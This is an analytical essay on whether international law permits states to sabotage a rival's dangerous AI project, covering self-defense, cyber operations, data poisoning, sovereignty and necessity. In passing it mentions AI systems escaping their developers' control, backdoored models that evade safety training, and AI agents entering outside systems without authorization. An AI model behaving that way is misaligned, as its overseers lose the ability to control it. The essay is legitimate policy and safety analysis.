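# Self-defense law and the sabotage of a foreign AI project judged too dangerous

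## The dispute and the basic rules on force between states

International law forbids states to use force against one another except in a few situations, the most important of which is self-defense. Governments worked out these rules with armies, ships and missiles in mind. Some strategists now expect a different danger, a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project that could harm other countries, or everyone, even though its owner has attacked nobody. A government that fears such a project might corrupt its training data, cut off its electricity, or bomb its data centers. No treaty deals with this situation, so lawyers must apply the general rules, and they must allow for the possibility that the two governments sincerely disagree about whether the danger exists.

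### The A and B example

In a hypothetical case, State B is 90 days from letting an AI system design its own successor. State A's government estimates a 10 percent chance that this step will lead to a catastrophic loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. B's government estimates the chance at 0.1 percent. A has its own AI project, which is six months behind B's.

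A government's danger threshold is the level of capability or risk at which it holds that an AI project must stop. A and B have a threshold disagreement, a sincere dispute over whether a given project has passed that level. Suppose both would stop any project with more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A estimates the chance for B's project at 10 percent, and B estimates it at 0.1 percent. They would disagree under any shared threshold between those two estimates. With a lower threshold they would agree that B must stop, and with a higher one they would agree that B may continue. Two governments could also share an estimate and still disagree because one tolerates more risk than the other.

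A's position in the race makes its motives harder to judge, because any delay to B helps A whether or not the 10 percent figure is right. A is on course to reach the same step in about nine months. If it intends to take that step, outsiders will want to know why it found 10 percent intolerable for B. A may have an answer, perhaps better safety methods. A government can also be honestly afraid and self-interested at the same time.

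The kind of harm A fears matters as much as the strength of its fear. A's officials may expect B to use the finished system against A, for instance to disable its power grid. They may expect B to lose control of the system, which would harm B's own people as well as A's, even though B intended nothing hostile. Or they may expect B to keep control and attack no one, but gain such a lasting advantage that A can never again refuse B's demands.

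Lawyers would treat these fears very differently, because self-defense is a response to an attack. Hostile use by B would be a familiar kind of attack, although it lies in the future and depends on a decision that B has not made. Loss of control is a grave danger, but it involves no attacker in the ordinary sense. Lasting superiority is the weakest ground for self-defense. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that a state may arm itself to any level unless it has accepted a limit, by treaty or otherwise. Yet the strategists who write about sabotage give the most weight to the fear of lasting superiority.

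### Who has proposed sabotage, and in what terms

The best-known account is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They coined the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state bids for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Sabotage here means any deliberate act that damages, corrupts or halts a project, from altering training data to launching a missile strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that they describe such attacks and do not advocate them, since in their view MAIM is already the situation the AI powers are in.

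*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates a descriptive claim from a normative one. The descriptive claim is that states will sabotage rivals that race toward superintelligence. The normative claim is that a world under that threat is the safest one available, so people should help bring it about. Delaney points out that Hendrycks and his co-authors defended both. They can fairly say that they have urged no government to bomb anything, but they did argue for making the standoff more stable and more likely, and it works only if the threat of sabotage is believable.

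Delaney also breaks the prediction into steps, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the target, though he notes that the logic applies to any pair of rivals. For the prediction to come true, China must first expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which he defines as AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. China must then act on that expectation strongly enough to set the American project back by at least six months. Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. He gives these steps probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies them to get roughly 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgment. His reasoning is more useful than the final figure because it shows the role each fear plays. The main fear is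 American superiority. Loss of control is a supporting reason, since an American system that escaped its makers would be no better for China than American dominance.

Delaney lists possible attacks from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs, deniable damage such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. He regards cyberattacks as already normal between rivals and strikes on civilian AI projects as far outside present norms. He also doubts that there is any clear red line, because even the automation of AI research, the usual candidate, happens gradually. A developer could enlarge its project in small steps and never give its rival an obvious moment to act, though he allows that a vague line can still deter. In the A and B example, A has an easier case because it can point to a date and an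 event.

The most discussed American proposal of 2026 is milder than its press coverage suggests. It appears in *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published on August 27, 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. In his summary, Stokes recommends a "scenario exercise" on the circumstances in which Washington might step in to halt a Chinese AGI effort and the means it might use. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary does not recommend a strike. Stokes is also less convinced that AGI would make a state superior than the MAIM argument requires. He thinks a state with AGI would still have to turn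 it into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, whereas CNAS presents its arrival as a stipulation and makes no judgment on whether or when it will come. The headline does have some basis. Stokes discusses sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and then, in a passage TechRadar quotes, a "final option" of missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he later said at an online event in early September that American agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This proposal to prepare the option and the evidence for it stops short of calling for its use.

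China is the likely target of such sabotage, and an editorial in its state-run press, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The editorial's language is harsh, but it raises a serious point about precedent. If one government may label another's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat, every government may do the same.

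In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Root (2026) modeled the race toward AGI as a series of games and worked out the players' most likely moves and payoffs in each. He found that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend), could give the players reason to cooperate against the technology's spread. Mark Beall, in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, reported talk in war colleges and Silicon Valley of bombing data centers, and called it irresponsible. A commentary in The Dispatch (2025) put military preemption at one end of the range of American proposals and urged humility, arguing that no one knew whether AGI was possible.

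### What the UN Charter prohibits and permits

The basic rule, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter of 1945, requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against "the territorial integrity or political independence of ...", or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. Force here means armed force and conduct with physical or comparable effects. At the founding conference in San Francisco, the other delegations rejected Brazil's proposal to extend the ban to economic pressure. A therefore does not use force by refusing to sell chips to B, but it does if it blows up the building that houses B's chips.

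A might argue that a narrow strike on one building falls outside the wording of the ban, because A wants none of B's territory and does not oppose B's independence. Britain made a similar argument in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after its navy had swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and the International Court rejected it. Most lawyers read the phrases about territory and independence as stressing the ban, not as a loophole for limited operations.

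The ban on threats is relevant to MAIM. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons (1996), the Court reasoned that a declared readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the force itself would be unlawful. A government that announced "we will destroy any project that passes this level" would therefore need a legal basis for using force when it made the announcement, before any attack.

The legal basis for using force can come from the UN Security Council, the right of self-defense, or the consent of the state concerned. Under Articles 39 and 42 of the UN Charter, the Council may find a threat to the peace and authorize force to deal with it. It need not wait for an attack, so in principle it could act on the danger that people will lose control of an AI system. But a decision takes nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.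 If the state running the AI project is one of those five, or one of them protects it, the state that wants to stop the project will get no authorization.

A state may invite foreign forces to act on its territory, and their actions do not violate its rights if it has validly consented to them. B thinks its project is safe, so it will not agree to sabotage today. It might agree quickly if its system escaped control and A had the means to shut it down.

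That leaves self-defense. Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means that other states may help the victim if it asks. The defender must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law adds two conditions that are not in the article, necessity and proportionality.

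Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force, while Article 51 gives the victim of an armed attack the right to respond with force. In *Nicaragua* the Court held that only the gravest forms of force count as armed attacks, and that their "scale and effects" distinguish them from lesser uses of force. On that view, a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands across a border in sufficient strength, but not if it only supplies a neighbor's rebels with weapons, though that may well be an unlawful use of force. Most states and scholars follow the Court, but the United States has long rejected the distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defense.

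In the example, A must first ask whether its planned sabotage amounts to force. If it does, A must show that B's project amounts to an armed attack, or to one about to begin. If A bombs the data center and cannot show this, A has probably committed an armed attack itself, and B may defend itself against A. No state has a right of self-defense against lawful self-defense, so only one of them can be in the right, though each may sincerely believe that it is.

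Lawyers disagree about the words "about to begin". Anticipatory self-defense is force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not started. Preventive force is used against a danger that may develop later but is not yet imminent. Some lawyers take "if an armed attack occurs" literally and reject both. Many accept the anticipatory kind within narrow limits that go back to the *Caroline* dispute of 1837. Few governments have openly claimed a right to the preventive kind, although the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 revived the argument. Politicians and journalists use "preemptive" for either kind. Global Times, for example, wrote that Stokes had floated a "preemptive strike". A strike on a country that has no AGI yet and has attacked no one would be preventive, unless the government that ordered it could show that an attack was imminent.

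### Custom, and the shortage of judges

The Charter does not define imminence, necessity or proportionality, so lawyers turn to customary international law. Customary law forms when states behave in a consistent way (practice) and do so because they believe the law requires or allows it (*opinio juris*). Both elements must be present. Heads of state regularly congratulate each other on national holidays, for example, but this is not customary law because nobody thinks they are legally bound to do it. Researchers' papers count as neither practice nor *opinio juris*. If American agencies one day acted on a plan like the one Stokes wants them to rehearse, and their government defended the act as lawful, that would be practice.

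A single strike would not settle the law. In *Nicaragua* the Court observed that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception confirms the rule. If A bombs B's data center and calls it self-defense, A leaves the ban on force in place but proposes a wider exception to it. Whether that exception becomes law depends on whether other governments support it or protest. Silence is harder to interpret. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react over time may show acceptance, but only if states were able to react and the circumstances called for it. A government may keep quiet because it agrees, because it depends on A for its security, or because it is privately relieved but would never endorse the principle. When scholars read the same record and disagree about anticipatory force, they are often disagreeing about how to interpret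 such silences.

Such disputes seldom come before a court that could resolve them. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, through a standing declaration, a treaty clause, or an agreement for that one case. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a standing declaration in force. The United States ended its own in 1986, while Nicaragua's case against it was pending. It had already stopped taking part in the case. After losing, it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply with the judgment.

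Even if both states were willing to go to the Court, time and secrecy would be obstacles. Nicaragua waited more than two years for its judgment, from April 1984 to June 1986, and B's deadline is 90 days away. The Court can order interim measures faster, as it did within about a month in that case, but it must first find that it probably has jurisdiction. A would also have to show the judges what its spies had learned, and B would have to hand over test results from its most valuable project. In practice, A would make its case in a letter to the Security Council after the sabotage, and other governments would judge it on whatever evidence A chose to release.

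## Sabotage that stays below the use of force

State A may be able to disrupt B's project by means that do not count as force. It would then not have to justify the sabotage as self-defense against an armed attack by B. Other rules would still restrict A, and governments disagree about what several of those rules require.

### Five acts and their effects

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the best-known study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the "scale and effects" test that *Nicaragua* used for armed attacks and applies it to the lower threshold for a use of force. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. The manual lists factors that governments would probably weigh, including how severe the harm is, how quickly and directly it follows, and whether the operation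 has a military character. Severity matters most. Injuring people or wrecking equipment will normally be enough, but causing mere inconvenience never is. A NATO-accredited center in Estonia hosted the project, but the experts involved wrote in a personal capacity, and their rules do not bind any state.

Many governments have since published their own positions, and most of them also compare cyber operations with physical force. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that operations causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably be uses of force. His examples were operations that trigger a nuclear plant meltdown, open a dam above a populated area or crash aircraft. In 2019 France went further and would not rule out that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force. The Netherlands took the same view that year of operations with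 a very serious financial or economic impact, but neither government set a threshold.

Of the five acts that A might consider, spying does the least damage. If A copies B's test results or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), B's computers keep running and its project goes on, so the spying is neither force nor sabotage. The Tallinn experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the way a state carries it out may. A's 10 percent estimate would probably depend on such spying.

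Corrupting training data makes B's system learn the wrong things, and B may lose months finding the fault and repeating the work. Nothing physical is broken, so this is very unlikely to be a use of force. It could become one if the corrupted system later ran machinery and caused an accident that A had foreseen. An operation that crippled B's whole economy might also qualify on the French or Dutch view, but a delay to one project falls far short of that.

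Malware that wrecks hardware does cause physical damage, and Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is a real case to judge it by. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, and that some of them thought it grave enough to be an armed attack.

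Many people call Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has, as the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen point out in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. Iran played down the damage, and a formal accusation would have drawn attention to it. Other governments may have wanted to keep the same option for themselves. States' silence is therefore weak evidence that they thought Stuxnet lawful. If A destroyed B's chips in a similar way, most lawyers would probably call it a use of force, at least when the damage was more than trivial.

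Cutting the power supply is the hardest of the five to classify, because much depends on who else loses electricity. An outage that stops one data center for a day and leaves its machines intact does less harm than malware that destroys them. A blackout that reaches hospitals and kills patients has effects close to those of a military attack. In December 2015, a cyberattack left about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without electricity for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia, but governments did not agree on whether the attack was a use of force. The case would be simpler if A blew up a substation, because that is a use of force even if the outage is short.

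A missile strike by A on the data center is a use of force under any test, and very probably an armed attack, even if the building is empty. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the bombardment of another state's territory. A's motives do not change the classification and matter, if at all, only to A's justification for the strike.

This ranking follows physical damage, which is a poor measure of the delay A wants to cause. Corrupted data might delay B by six months and involve no force, while B might repair a bombed substation in two weeks and still have a serious complaint under the Charter. A government that follows legal advice therefore has a reason to prefer hidden data corruption to open destruction.

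### Corn and Jensen's case for lawful data sabotage

In *“Attacking” Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023) examine whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data on which China trains its AI. Corn is a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command. He and Jensen worry less about loss of control than about who will win the AI race. They think China's mass collection of data gives it an advantage but also makes it vulnerable, because small changes to a data set can alter how the finished system behaves.

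They first consider China's conduct and conclude that its AI research is extremely unlikely to be an imminent armed attack on the United States, or even a use of force against it. The United States therefore cannot claim self-defense. In most cases the research is not an unlawful intervention in American affairs either. If it were, the United States might be able to respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take against a wrongdoer. On this reasoning, B does not wrong A merely by building a powerful AI system.

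They then consider which rules the sabotage itself would break. They think data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, is unlikely to amount to force. A state that uses no force needs no right of self-defense, so the long debate about imminence "can quickly fall away". The main remaining obstacle is the ban on coercive intervention, which they think some but not all operations would violate. As with espionage, they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. A carefully limited operation might therefore break no rule, though they say they are not advocating one.

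The argument relies on an old presumption that states are free to act unless a rule forbids it. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, held that one cannot presume restrictions on the independence of states. On that approach, B must name the rule A broke. Corn and Jensen also cite peacetime precedents, including the "Farewell Dossier" episode of the early 1980s. They say the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that led to a major pipeline disaster, though others dispute whether that sabotage happened.

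Such episodes are weak evidence of a customary right to commit sabotage, because custom requires states to claim the right as well as act on it, and a state that acts secretly and denies it has made no such claim. The comparison with espionage is also imperfect, since sabotage, unlike most spying, deprives the target of something it had. Still, B has to show that A used coercion or violated B's sovereignty, not just that the sabotage was hostile.

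### When sabotage is coercive

A state may not use coercion to intervene in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself. The Court's examples in *Nicaragua* were a state's political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. Whether to develop an AI system is normally such a matter. The prohibition protects whatever international law leaves B free to decide, so if A argued that a danger to the whole world is not B's private business, it would need to identify a rule that already restricts B's project.

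Corn and Jensen argue that whether an operation is coercive depends on the outcome the saboteur intends, and that neither the type of data nor the fact of its corruption settles the question. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions, or to take away a choice that the law reserves to China, the operation might be coercive. They would judge each case separately, looking at where the data came from and how valuable it was at that stage of development. They acknowledge that there is very little state practice to go on.

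Their test counts more heavily against A than against a state that only wants to slow a competitor. The competitor can still carry on, though with worse data, whereas A wants to stop B's government from taking a particular step it has decided on, which is much closer to dictating B's actions.

Lawyers also disagree about the meaning of coercion. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, distinguished two accounts of it in a 2023 article. On one account, coercion works like extortion, by pressuring a government to change its mind. Sabotage that B has not noticed puts no pressure on B, so it would not be coercive. On the other account, a state also coerces another if it deprives it of control over its own affairs, whether or not the victim knows. Britain's attorney general similarly described unlawful intervention in a 2022 speech as depriving a state of its freedom of control over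 matters it may decide freely.

Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese international lawyer, nevertheless thinks that corrupting training data falls outside the British principle, because covertly manipulating the data leaves a state free to choose its policy (*The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, 2026). This seems right if the saboteur plants a hidden flaw and lets the project continue. It is less convincing if the sabotage prevents B from taking the planned step, because B then has a policy it cannot carry out.

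The law on coercion poses a problem for the theory of mutual sabotage. If A openly threatens B with further sabotage unless B stops, A is coercing B on either account. A secret operation with no demand is the easiest to defend as lawful, but it deters no one until B discovers it.

### The disputed rule of sovereignty

B might also say that A violated its sovereignty merely by entering its computers. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even if it is neither forcible nor coercive. Corn is a well-known opponent of this view. In 2017 he and Robert Taylor, a former US Defense Department lawyer, argued that sovereignty is a principle underlying other rules, not itself a rule that such operations can break.

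Kurosaki divides governments into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to computer systems on a state's territory violates its sovereignty, whatever the effects. The Tallinn experts, Japan and most Western governments find a violation only if there is physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions. The third camp wants to keep its freedom to operate in foreign networks. Britain does not accept a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace. The United States says that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", without saying whether sovereignty is a rule of its own.

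The table applies these views, and the test for force, to the five acts.

| Act by A | Use of force? | Breach of sovereignty for France and the African Union? | Breach of sovereignty for the Tallinn experts and Japan? | Position under the British view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying through B's networks | No | Yes | Usually not | No separate breach |
| Corrupting training data | Very unlikely | Yes | Disputed until the system visibly fails | Unlawful only if coercive |
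| Malware that wrecks hardware | Probably, if the damage is more than trivial | Yes | Yes | Unlawful as force, if the damage is serious enough |
| Cutting power by cyber means | Depends on the harm to people and property | Yes | Yes, if systems lose their function | Unlawful if coercive or forcible |
| Missile strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlawful as force |

The difference between the camps is clearest when training data is corrupted. Kurosaki cites research in which an attacker could have corrupted parts of the data used to train major AI models for as little as $60. A corrupted model can behave normally until a specific trigger appears, perhaps months or years later. The model has arguably lost functionality from the start, but B cannot prove this until the fault appears. On the Tallinn view, B's protection may therefore come too late to help.

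B might have a stronger claim if it can show that the project serves its government. Tsvetelina van Benthem, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), notes that the Tallinn experts recognized two bases for a violation of sovereignty: infringement of territorial integrity, and interference with inherently governmental functions. She adds that Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and suggests that such designations may affect how the obligation applies. A's sabotage is easier to describe as interference with the work of government if B's tax offices or hospitals depend on the data center than if only researchers use it.

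Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving toward the strict French and African view. The African Union's position represents 55 states, and governments everywhere have begun to treat AI systems as security assets. He accepts, however, that majority support is not enough to establish custom. The position of the states a rule specially affects also matters, and two of the most active in cyberspace have not accepted the strict view. For now, A could defend data corruption as lawful and B could call it a violation, each with respectable authority.

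A also has to consider its own project. If A maintains that corrupting B's data breaks no rule, it can't claim that B breaks one by corrupting A's data, so it loses the right to take countermeasures. Kurosaki sees the United States and Britain in this position. They resisted a strict rule to protect their intelligence operations, but they now own AI systems that such a rule would protect.

A law scholar interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War* proposed a norm against armed responses to attacks on big data that do not directly harm people or property. Under such a norm, B could not respond to corrupted data with armed force, but it could still call the corruption unlawful.

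### Countermeasures and B's duty of care

If A has broken a rule, its act may still be excused as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer comply with its duties. The International Law Commission (ILC) set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility (2001), which courts frequently apply as custom. B must already have broken an obligation to A. A must call on B to comply and, unless the case is urgent, announce its measures and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and A must end them once B complies.

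Secret sabotage fits these conditions badly. B is unlikely to change its conduct in response to something it has not noticed. Britain and some other governments hold that a state need not always give notice before a covert cyber countermeasure, but its purpose must still be to make B comply. A would also struggle to meet the reversibility condition if it destroyed hardware. A temporary outage, or damage to data that B can restore, would be easier to defend.

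A's greatest problem is that it can take countermeasures only against a breach that has already occurred, not one it merely expects. Its best candidate for such a breach is a violation of the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The standard is called due diligence, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent the harm but not to guarantee success.

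Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says this duty "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the development and use of AI agents on their territory. It adds that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, but an agent's behavior may be hard to foresee. B could make the same point about its new system, though less easily after AI agents entered outside systems without authorization in 2026.

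Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that existing law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about whether that threat is real. They start from the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Druzin and his co-authors consider this a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. They combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people against threats, and they think this duty covers threats that cross borders.

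Their best support comes from the law of the sea. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence and held that the duty applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. If the same standard covered AI, B would have to examine A's evidence and take reasonable precautions rather than simply rely on its own estimate of 0.1 percent.

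Substantial authority weighs against extending the principle that far, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as general or customary law. Some scholars confine the principle to the environment, and others think it permits states to regulate but doesn't require them to. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it. B would therefore not have to prove its project safe merely because A had raised a doubt. The claim that every state must already regulate AI's extinction risk is more an argument for developing the law than a statement of settled law. Even if courts accepted it, B would have the duty to regulate, and A would gain no general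 power to regulate in B's place.

A has a better argument about procedure. In 2015 the International Court found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the environmental impact of a road along the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. Under the ILC's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, states should also assess risky activities and notify and consult the states those activities may affect. The articles are not a treaty, and the ILC wrote them for activities with physical consequences. But they cover activities with a "low probability" of disastrous harm, so even a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe might call for an assessment and consultations, and A and B would not have to resolve their dispute before B had to act. Under the articles, B would also have to wait up to six months for A's response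 before authorizing the activity, which is planned for 90 days from now.

Procedural duties can also let A take countermeasures sooner. Under the articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. If B's duty is to prevent a catastrophe, A cannot take countermeasures until the catastrophe has begun. But B can breach a duty to assess and consult much earlier, by refusing to do either.

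A breach of that kind would justify only a limited response. If B has refused to consult, A may put pressure on B to consult, for example by suspending its own duties under a trade or aviation agreement. A might also interrupt the project briefly. Ruining the project would be far out of proportion to the breach. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court found that Czechoslovakia could not excuse its diversion of the river as a countermeasure, although Hungary had broken their treaty first. The diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water and was therefore disproportionate.

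A would also be acting on its own judgment of what B had done. The ILC allows this, but its commentary warns that a state relying on its own assessment does so "at its own risk". If the assessment is wrong, the state may be responsible for an unlawful act. Suppose A corrupts B's data because it believes that B never assessed the danger, when B had in fact done so properly. A's sincere belief would not make the countermeasure lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether the law of self-defense makes more allowance for mistakes.

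### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity seems to suit A better, because it does not require B to have done anything wrong. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, a state may breach a duty if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole. The plea fails if the duty excludes necessity, or if the state contributed to the situation.

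In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled oil into the sea. After other efforts failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil left on board. It offered no legal justification at the time, but stressed the extreme danger and the failure of other means. No government protested. The ILC later treated the incident as an example of necessity.

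In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, by contrast, the Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in a 1977 treaty to build a system of dams, but it stopped work in 1989, arguing that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the ecology of the Danube. The Court accepted necessity as a rule of customary law, available only in exceptional cases, and held that the state invoking it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions exist.

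A would have little trouble identifying an essential interest. The Court accepted that Hungary's concern for its natural environment was one, and the survival of A's population plainly qualifies. If A's real concern is that B will become the stronger power, its case is much weaker, because few states would accept that a rival has an essential interest in staying ahead of them.

The peril must also be grave and imminent. A catastrophic loss of control would be grave enough, but the Court told Hungary that it could not rely on the mere fear of a possible peril. A distant danger may count as imminent if, at the relevant time, it is certain and inevitable. B's planned date is close, but A itself puts the chance of catastrophe at only 10 percent. A could argue that a 10 percent risk of a global disaster is itself a present peril, just as an unstable dam is a present peril to the people living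 beside it. That argument is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the Court's language.

The ILC leaves more room for doubt. It recognizes in its commentary that informed experts may disagree about whether a peril exists, how serious it is and what can prevent it. Uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A would therefore need evidence of the danger that could persuade someone outside its own government, but not certainty that B will lose control. Test results that showed B's system evading its controls would help A's case, while a secret estimate that put the risk at 10 percent would not.

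Sabotage must also be the only way to deal with the peril, so the plea is unavailable if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The Court thought that Hungary had other means of protecting its water. Britain could bomb the tanker because it had already tried other remedies. A would have to explain why it could not persuade B by sharing its evidence, offering its safety methods or proposing that both states pause.

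The chosen act must also protect the interest, and it is doubtful that corrupting data would. Kurosaki notes that hidden malicious behavior can survive standard safety training. If A fears that B's system will be uncontrollable, tampering with its training data could increase the danger. Briefly cutting the system's power would be easier to defend, as long as the outage did not spread.

A must also consider the harm its sabotage would do to others. The ILC expects a reasonable assessment of all the competing interests, not just A's own view of them. The owners of the *Torrey Canyon* had little left to lose because the ship was already a wreck, whereas B's project may be central to its economy and defense. Delaying the project by a few weeks might leave B's essential interests intact, but causing a regional blackout would not.

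A's own AI project could also undermine its plea of necessity, because a state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation. The Court held this against Hungary, which had signed the 1977 treaty and had agreed to speed up the work only months before stopping it in 1989. The ILC explains that the contribution must be substantial, not merely incidental, to rule out the plea. B would say that it hurried because A was six months behind and trying to catch up. If A had refused an offer of a joint pause, that would also count strongly against it. A would reply that B alone decided to let an AI system design its successor. Tribunals can disagree on such questions even when considering the same events. After Argentina's financial crisis of 2001, the arbitrators in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) found that the government had contributed substantially to the crisis, while those in *LG&E v.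 Argentina* (2006) found no proof that it had.

Even if the plea succeeded, A would have to resume compliance once the peril had passed, and the ILC leaves open whether A must compensate B for material loss.

### Why neither excuse covers force

Under Article 50 of the ILC's articles, countermeasures may not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force. Even if B had clearly broken its duty of care, A could not bomb the data center as a countermeasure, or wreck its hardware if that damage amounted to force.

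The exclusion works differently for necessity. Under Article 26, no such excuse can justify breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ban on aggression is the standard example. The ILC also explains that necessity does not cover conduct that other rules regulate in their own terms, and it names the rules on force in particular. Those rules already provide for urgent danger through self-defense and the Security Council. If necessity could excuse force, a state could strike when there was no armed attack to respond to and escape the limits of Article 51.

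Most lawyers do not accept necessity as a separate ground for force, but there has been some dissent. In 1980 Roberto Ago, who had led the ILC's work on state responsibility, suggested that some limited incursions into foreign territory might fall short of aggression and so remain open to a plea of necessity. Belgium invoked necessity before the International Court in 1999 as one of its defenses of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the Court never ruled on the argument. The *Torrey Canyon* incident does not help A much, because Britain bombed a wrecked merchant ship outside any state's territory and no state treated this as force against it. If A wants to use force against a data center inside B, it will have to rely on self-defense.

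## Whether a dangerous AI project can be an armed attack

No level of danger alone gives A a right of self-defense. A must explain what B's armed attack would consist of, which depends on whether A fears hostile use, lasting superiority or loss of control.

### Planned hostile use

Suppose B finishes its system and uses it to shut down A's power grid in winter, killing hundreds of people. Most lawyers would call that an armed attack, and the use of AI would make no difference. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the Charter's rules cover any use of force, whatever the weapon. But B has not done this yet, so A must show that B has decided to carry out such an attack.

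The tribunals that tried German and Japanese leaders after the Second World War weighed evidence of this sort. Germany's leaders argued that they invaded Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. The Nuremberg tribunal studied their planning documents and concluded that no imminent landing had prompted the invasion. The Netherlands declared war on Japan on December 8, 1941, before Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies. The Tokyo tribunal accepted this as self-defense because Japan had already decided to attack and the Dutch knew the attack was coming.

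For A, comparable evidence would be an order to use the system against A, a list of targets, or rehearsals on a copy of A's power grid. Malicious software that B had hidden in A's networks would also help, but only somewhat. Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) that states have not treated planting such software as a use of force, however large the intrusion. He thinks planting it may be an unlawful threat of force.

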